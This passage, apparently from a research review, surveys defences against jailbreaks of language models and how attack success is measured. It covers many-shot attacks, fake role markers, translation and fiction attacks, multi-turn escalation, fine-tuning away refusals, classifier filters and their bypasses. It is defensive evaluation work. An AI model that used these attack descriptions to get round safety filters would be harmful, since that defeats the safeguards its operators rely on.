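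The seven utility tests also don't measure the ability most obviously at risk, which is learning a new task from many examples in the prompt. A refusal inserted between the user's last example and the model's answer could interrupt the pattern the user wanted the model to follow.

The main table is also labelled as showing attacks with 32 demonstrations, which conflicts with a separate experiment that varied the number. There, Llama reached the same 63.5% at 64 demonstrations, while Qwen2.5 7B had a rate of 22.0% at 32 and reached the main table's 39.5% only at 256, the most tested. The main table may therefore give each model's worst result instead of its result at 32. That wouldn't undermine the finding that SafeEnd helped, since attack success with it stayed low from 32 to 256 demonstrations, but it leaves unclear which attacks the comparison with other defences used.

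More importantly, the researchers did not test SafeEnd against attackers who knew about it, even though they have published the added example, which is the same in every conversation. Ordinary refusal examples were much weaker against informed attackers, so the 2.8% figure probably overstates the protection SafeEnd would give once widely used.

### Examples combined with a system prompt

Many developers already put safety instructions in the system message and may add examples for other reasons. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two work well together. A role prompt described the model as a safe and helpful assistant, and a task prompt defined its task as giving safe responses. The researchers then added three examples, either harmless trivia questions with answers or harmful requests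 with refusals.

They reported the share of safe replies to 520 harmful requests, each combined with six jailbreaks, none of them a many-shot attack. Trivia examples raised that share by up to 4.3 percentage points with role prompts and lowered it by up to 21.2 with task prompts, but these figures aren't evidence about safety examples. When the examples were refusals, the largest gain was 4.5 points and the largest loss 15.9.

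| Model | No prompt | Role prompt | Role + trivia | Role + refusals | Task prompt | Task + trivia | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | 84.3% | 94.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 97.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.5% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.0% | 94.6% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
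| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 52.0% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

The role prompt and the task prompt both helped every model. The average share of safe replies rose from 75% to 95% with the role prompt and to 91% with the task prompt. Adding examples could undo this improvement. Qwen 7B with the task prompt and trivia examples was less safe than Qwen 7B with no safety text.

The evidence that examples strengthen role prompts is much weaker. Wang and colleagues reported average gains of about two points, but these exclude the reasoning model, which is included in the average losses for task prompts. When all five models in the table are included, trivia changed the safety of role prompts by an average of +0.1 points and refusals by −0.9. Across the study's four datasets, the average changes in safety and refusals were −0.6 and −0.9 points for role prompts. For task prompts,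 they were −3.0 and −4.0 points, though these varied a great deal.

The researchers suggest that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task. They did not measure attention, and their results don't fit the second idea very well. By their explanation, the refusals should do more damage than the trivia because they are longer, but for Llama 2 and Qwen 7B the trivia did more damage. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the prompts contained at most three examples. A developer could reasonably conclude that any examples added to a safety prompt need testing on the particular model, especially a reasoning model.

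The study compared the defences by how often models gave safe replies, not by how often they refused harmless questions. It therefore can't show whether the two prompts that greatly increased safe replies also made the models less useful to ordinary users.

### Removing role markers

A company that runs a model can also remove text from the prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery tried attacks with made-up role markers, which show what happens when the company strips the standard markers from user input.

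Without any fine-tuning, this defence was very effective on Llama 3.1 8B for some behaviours. On the three collections of harmful requests, the share of appropriate replies to the longest attacks rose from 56–79% to at least 99%, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On insults, it rose only from 4% to 27%, though the final share was 46% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. Combined with fine-tuning, the defence raised the share to 98–100% on all four collections, by Claude's ratings.

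Anil and colleagues had found no such protection on Claude 2.0. Changing the labels in the demonstrations shifted the intercept of the power law but left the slope about the same. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their own result came partly from their model's weakness, since a small model may fail to recognise an unfamiliar marker as the start of an assistant's message when a larger one would. If so, the protection will shrink as models improve. There is also evidence that models often infer a passage's role from its style, which suggests that removing the labels removes only some of the cues.

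Filtering a model's special markers out of prompts should hardly affect ordinary users, since few have any reason to type them. That makes it a sensible extra safeguard. But it works only where a company controls what reaches the model, so the developer of an open model can't rely on it once other people run copies.

### Filters trained from written rules

Filters don't depend on the model refusing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's input, and the other checks the model's output as it appears.

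Both learn from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. The permitted categories are mainly meant to limit over-refusal by showing the classifier where the boundary lies.

The developers give these rules to a language model without refusal training, which writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. The developers then expand the data by translating it, paraphrasing it and wrapping it in known kinds of jailbreak, and an automated process adds further attacks, including long and multi-turn ones. They add a large pool of harmless conversations collected from contractors and fine-tune the classifiers on the result. They can cover a new danger by changing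 the rules and generating new data.

The output classifier can't wait for a complete answer, because users expect to see text as the model writes it. After every token, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Training minimises

λ · L_text + Σ L(y, pₜ),

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, pₜ is the estimate after t tokens, and L penalises wrong estimates. L_text is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, which helps the classifier keep its general knowledge of language, and λ sets its weight.

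Sharma and colleagues list many-shot attacks among those the output classifier mitigates. This makes sense because the classifier processes only the model's answer, not the hundreds of demonstrations that may have changed it.

To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to break it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. The test used ten questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody had obtained all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, this version also refused far too many ordinary requests.

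A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was more practical. With the classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that had not appeared in training, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on Anthropic's real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

### Cheaper filters that read the whole exchange

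Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to reduce both drawbacks. Further testing had shown that separate filters for the question and the answer could miss harm that was clear only when the two were read together. The team therefore replaced them with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer in the context of the conversation. Microsoft's filters had improved for the same reason when they began to process earlier messages.

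The first exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair, because it used a larger model to check outputs. To save money, the researchers added a cheap first stage that checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better classifier. The average cost is then

c₁ + f · c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of traffic that reaches the second. In the first version, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and f was about 10%, so the average was roughly 0.43 of c₂. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, since a false alarm there only leads to a second check.

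In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the protected model already computes. The researchers estimate that, for a mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Because c₁ is close to zero and 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage, the average computation falls to about 0.055 of c₂, an eighth of the previous figure.

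The probe needed a different training method because a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, but the training label covers all of it. If half of the exchanges with a certain opening later turn harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe's estimate towards 50% during that opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged the probe's score z over 16 tokens and weighted each position in proportion to e^z. A position with a score of 5 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of −5. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation.

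On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe did nearly as well as a fine-tuned classifier. Combining the two worked better than either alone, since they tended to make different mistakes. The recordings were at most 20,000 tokens long, so the comparison doesn't cover the longest many-shot attacks.

The researchers paid outsiders to attack all four systems. They counted a method as a serious weakness if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

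| System | Running cost (old pair = 100) | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and well explained. If the old pair raised the cost of running a model by about 24%, as it did in the 2025 test, the new system would raise it by less than 1%.

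The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 serious weaknesses, but even then chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed between tests. Encouragingly, nobody in the paid programme found a method that answered all eight questions on either of the last two systems. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

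### Who bears the cost of false alarms

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported a year earlier. Most of that improvement must have come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds, rules or traffic, because the old design refused only 0.073% in their own comparison. The system that needs the least compute also refused slightly more than the two before it.

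Even so, one refusal in 2,000 requests is a very low rate, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. For most people, filters of this kind hardly affect ordinary use. The average is less reassuring for scientists, because most traffic has nothing to do with chemistry or biology. If 1% of requests concerned legitimate work near the restricted subjects, and all the refusals fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of those requests were refused. This example is invented, but Cunningham and colleagues did find that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A refusal rate for working chemists and biologists would be more informative than one for all users.

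The low rates also depend on the subject being narrow. A filter for weapons of mass destruction can ignore nearly everything people write about. Fraud, harassment and extremism are much closer to everyday conversation and to legitimate work with harmful text. An output filter can't distinguish a new threat in the model's answer from one translated from the user's own document. An exchange classifier has the information to do so, but its developers would have to write the distinction into the rules and test it on people who do this work.

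## What attack success rates measure and how recent models compare

Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as serious only if it got detailed answers to most of their questions, while Dai and Patel counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success. Each definition suited its purpose, but the resulting success rates are hardly comparable.

Comparing recent models is harder still, because some published results are for a model alone and others are for a model behind a developer's safeguards. Open-weight models are a separate case, since anyone can download them and run them without safeguards.

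### What a judge counts as success

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests and its replies fall into five groups. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of reply | Replies | Judge counts any non-refusal | Judge counts harmful content | Judge counts complete, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 40 | no | no | no |
| Repeats or translates the request | 15 | yes | no | no |
| Discusses the subject safely | 10 | yes | no | no |
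| Harmful, but wrong or missing essential parts | 15 | yes | yes | no |
| Harmful, complete and correct | 20 | yes | yes | yes |
| Success rate | | 60% | 35% | 20% |

All three rates are accurate. The first measures how often the model failed to refuse, and the last is closer to measuring how much help an attacker would get. But a reader who saw 60% in one paper and 20% in another could easily conclude that the second paper tested a much safer model.

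### How far judges disagree

Real judges can differ by even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. The first judge counted any reply that contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a Qwen3 model that followed the scoring rules of StrongREJECT:

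score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the reply is. A score above 0.5 counted as success, so a reply rated 3 and 4 passed but one rated 3 and 3 did not.

An attack that translated requests into less widely used languages had a success rate of 96.0% by the first judge, 62.7% by the second and 2.7% by the third. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English. The model apparently treated the request as a translation exercise, so its reply contained neither a refusal nor any help. Studies of disguised tasks that measure success by the absence of refusal phrases risk making the same mistake of counting such replies as successes.

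One judge's rates cannot easily be converted into another's. An attack based on nested fiction scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the StrongREJECT rules, whereas for translation the classifier gave the higher rate.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied eight existing judging methods to the same 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, after removing replies with obvious refusal phrases. People had labelled a reply as a success if it showed an understanding of the request and answered it completely, clearly and on topic. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), which later used the same data, reports 73 successes. The success rate each method would have given can be calculated from the published error rates.

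| Judge | Implied success rate | Share of the human-labelled successes it found |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 22% | – |
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 0% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT rules | 8% | 26% |
| HarmBench, prompted judge | 34% | 81% |
| JailbreakRadar | 92% | 99% |
| JailMeter | 22% | 95% |

JailMeter, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, tries to ignore the story-telling and disclaimers that often surround a jailbroken answer. Language models split the reply into pieces, select those that bear on the original question, and revise the selection to improve

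quality = relevance − β(1 − conciseness),

where β sets the penalty for keeping unnecessary text. A final model judges only the selected pieces. The method agreed with the human labels on 97.3% of the replies.

That figure probably overstates how well JailMeter performs, because Huang and colleagues designed both the judge and the labelling rule. Mu retested six judges on the same replies and on a second set of 400, using the same language model for the five judges that needed one. JADES, which divides a request into weighted sub-questions, did best on both sets, agreeing with the human labels 95.2% of the time on JailMeter's own data and 92.3% on the other set.

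StrongREJECT came second in Mu's tests, although it had missed most of the successful attacks in Huang and colleagues' version. On a measure that combines missed successes and false alarms, it scored 37.5% with GPT-4o mini and 85.0% with Mu's newer Qwen model. Papers therefore need to name both the rules and the model that applied them.

### Empty jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks stop a model from refusing but don't get a useful answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that existing judging methods greatly overstated jailbreaks' success compared with human judgments, partly because attacks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable.

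Huang and colleagues reran 11 jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models, and several did much worse than their inventors had reported. These methods often rewrote a request until it no longer asked for the original harmful content, so the model was answering a milder question. Success rates were generally lower on newer models. Some small models also had low rates, but only because they could not follow the attack's instructions.

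Even strict judges rarely check whether an answer is true. Under JailMeter's rule, a complete and confident set of wrong instructions could count as a success. Checking whether real dangerous answers are correct would require experts and a collection of verified harmful material. Huang and colleagues describe an alternative by Nikolić and colleagues, who trained models to refuse subjects such as maths, then tested whether jailbreaks recovered the correct answers. This design separates correct answers from convincing ones, though Huang and colleagues fairly object that such questions may not resemble real malicious requests.

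### Attempts, test questions and judges' mistakes

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. They cite a published comparison on Llama 2 13B in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first score was based on the most harmful of 392 replies to each request, and the second on a single reply. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of success, 392 replies will include at least one success 98% of the time.

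Sending a plain request many times can succeed about as often as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply judged successful. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

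Some test questions labeled harmful are not harmful. One collection of 160 included ten about political activities. Of the ten, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable.

A judge's mistakes affect the result according to

measured rate = true rate × share of successes caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate.

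In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harmful replies from the first system and wrongly flags more harmless replies from the second. False alarms matter most for well-defended models. If 1% of replies are harmful and a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is 5.9%.

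An attack's success rate also depends on its settings, such as the number of demonstrations. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) objects to reporting only the result from the best settings. It recommends reporting how far the best result is from the average, and how many requests get an unsafe reply under at least one combination of settings.

### What likelihood adds

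Negative log-likelihood can reveal a change before any harmful reply appears, as it did in Kim and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B.

Sampling many replies can also detect a small risk. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of their 50 unmodified requests once, every reply contained a refusal phrase. When they sent each request 100 times, half the requests got at least one reply that passed the StrongREJECT rules. In an informal manual check, the figure was 42%. The researchers suggest that safety training may make harmful replies less likely without ruling them out, though some of the extra replies were incoherent.

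Likelihood also has limits as a measure. The average negative log-likelihood covers every token in an answer, so it can fall because the model has picked up the style or layout of the demonstrations, even if the model still nearly always begins with a refusal. With a reasoning model, the probability of an answer also depends on the chain of thought, so researchers would need to average over many chains. Likelihood also doesn't account for filters outside the model, which could block every harmful answer without changing the model's probabilities.

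### A model alone and behind safeguards

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, compares the model with and without the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service.

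| Test | No system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects | 0% | 0.34% |
| Conversations handled well throughout, child safety | 84% | 100% |
| Conversations handled well throughout, suicide and self-harm | 60% | 94% |

The system prompt cut unsafe replies to single requests from 5.3% to 0.5%, with few extra refusals, in a test covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. Neither rate includes the effect of the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds in production, so the full system offers more protection than even the lower rate reflects. Anthropic had also found that the claude.ai prompt made Claude Opus 5 safer.

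Without these additions, newer models are not always safer. With no system prompt, Mythos 5 had given safe replies to 97.09% of the single requests and Opus 5 to 96.34%. Most of the gap between Opus 5 and the newer model came from questions about illegal drugs, where the newer model tended to refuse the explicit request but then add practical details. Anthropic graded these replies strictly, and many discouraged drug use.

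The conversation tests resemble step-by-step escalation, because another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers towards a harmful result. Reviewers found Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. A new set of conversations about influence operations also includes disguised tasks, such as classifying posts or editing copy for a deceptive campaign. Partial help counts as a failure in this set.

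Outside testers attacked Fable 5.1 with its cybersecurity safeguards in place. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. An automated attacker from Gray Swan got useful information for 2 of 200 queries, both of which also had legitimate uses. These are good results, but they are weak evidence of how the model handles attacks on subjects that the safeguards don't cover.

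A high blocking rate can also apply to only one technique. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked one technique "in over 99% of cases". That technique had led the US government to impose export controls. The figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques.

Developers and attackers may disagree about whether a jailbreak happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after its launch, though Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic rates a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A reply that counts as a success in a research paper could score very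 low on all four.

### Government and independent tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combines two years of results. According to the government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, safeguards were improving, but every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

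In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that his team had found universal jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested, although finding them had become much harder. The summary of his talk calls this a "100% jailbreak success rate". This figure is the share of models on which a dedicated team eventually succeeded, so it can't be compared with success rates measured as a share of requests. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

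Company reports are hard to compare. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* notes that Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 came from campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI reported a different measure of jailbreak resistance for GPT-5.

The security company Promptfoo tested GPT-5.2 and found that the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations, according to another VentureBeat article. This is consistent with the decline that Salmani and Lewis found over long conversations, but it is a poor guide to OpenAI's current models, which are much newer.

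### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the system prompt and filters, and can fine-tune it to stop refusing. GPT-OSS-20B resisted demonstrations well in Dai and Patel's tests, but a user could remove that resistance by fine-tuning the model. Tests of the original weights therefore show how the model behaves as released, but may greatly overstate the safety of altered versions.

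In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems on 264 harmful requests, first unmodified and then inside 11 kinds of jailbreak. The average share of unsafe replies rose by about 7.6 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. It rose by about 21 points for the three smaller systems (up to 31 billion parameters). If the average gives every system equal weight, the rate for the five larger systems hardly changed overall.

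Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues caution that these systems may have misunderstood the altered requests, or refused because they recognised a jailbreak's style. The automated judges tended to label safe replies as unsafe. With only eight systems tested, the link between size and robustness is tentative.

Developers might make open models harder to misuse by removing dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo it. The result may not apply to language models, because protein models are specialised for biology.

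### Which tests use demonstrations

Most of these results don't show how a model would respond to hundreds of harmful examples in a prompt. Anthropic's harmful-request tests used single requests and simulated conversations. The MLCommons benchmark excluded multi-turn attacks and kept its exact prompts private, and its headline results give no separate figure for attacks that use examples. The GPT-5.2 result was for conversations.

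Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack with 20 harmful demonstrations. It succeeded on 0% of requests to Llama 2 7B, 2% of those to Qwen3 8B and 44% of those to Vicuna 7B, as scored by the StrongREJECT rules. Vicuna had already answered 24% when asked directly. The researchers limited Llama 2 and Vicuna to 2,048 tokens of context, or about 100 per demonstration, so some of the demonstrations may not have fit.

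The most direct evidence on more recent commercial models is that attacks on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 succeeded more often as the number of harmful demonstrations increased. The effect had therefore not disappeared from those models, but this result doesn't show how large it is in the newest ones or how much of it gets past a developer's filters. A developer could measure both by giving one current model the same requests with increasing numbers of demonstrations, testing the model first on its own, then with its usual system prompt, and finally with its filters, using the same judge and number of attempts throughout.
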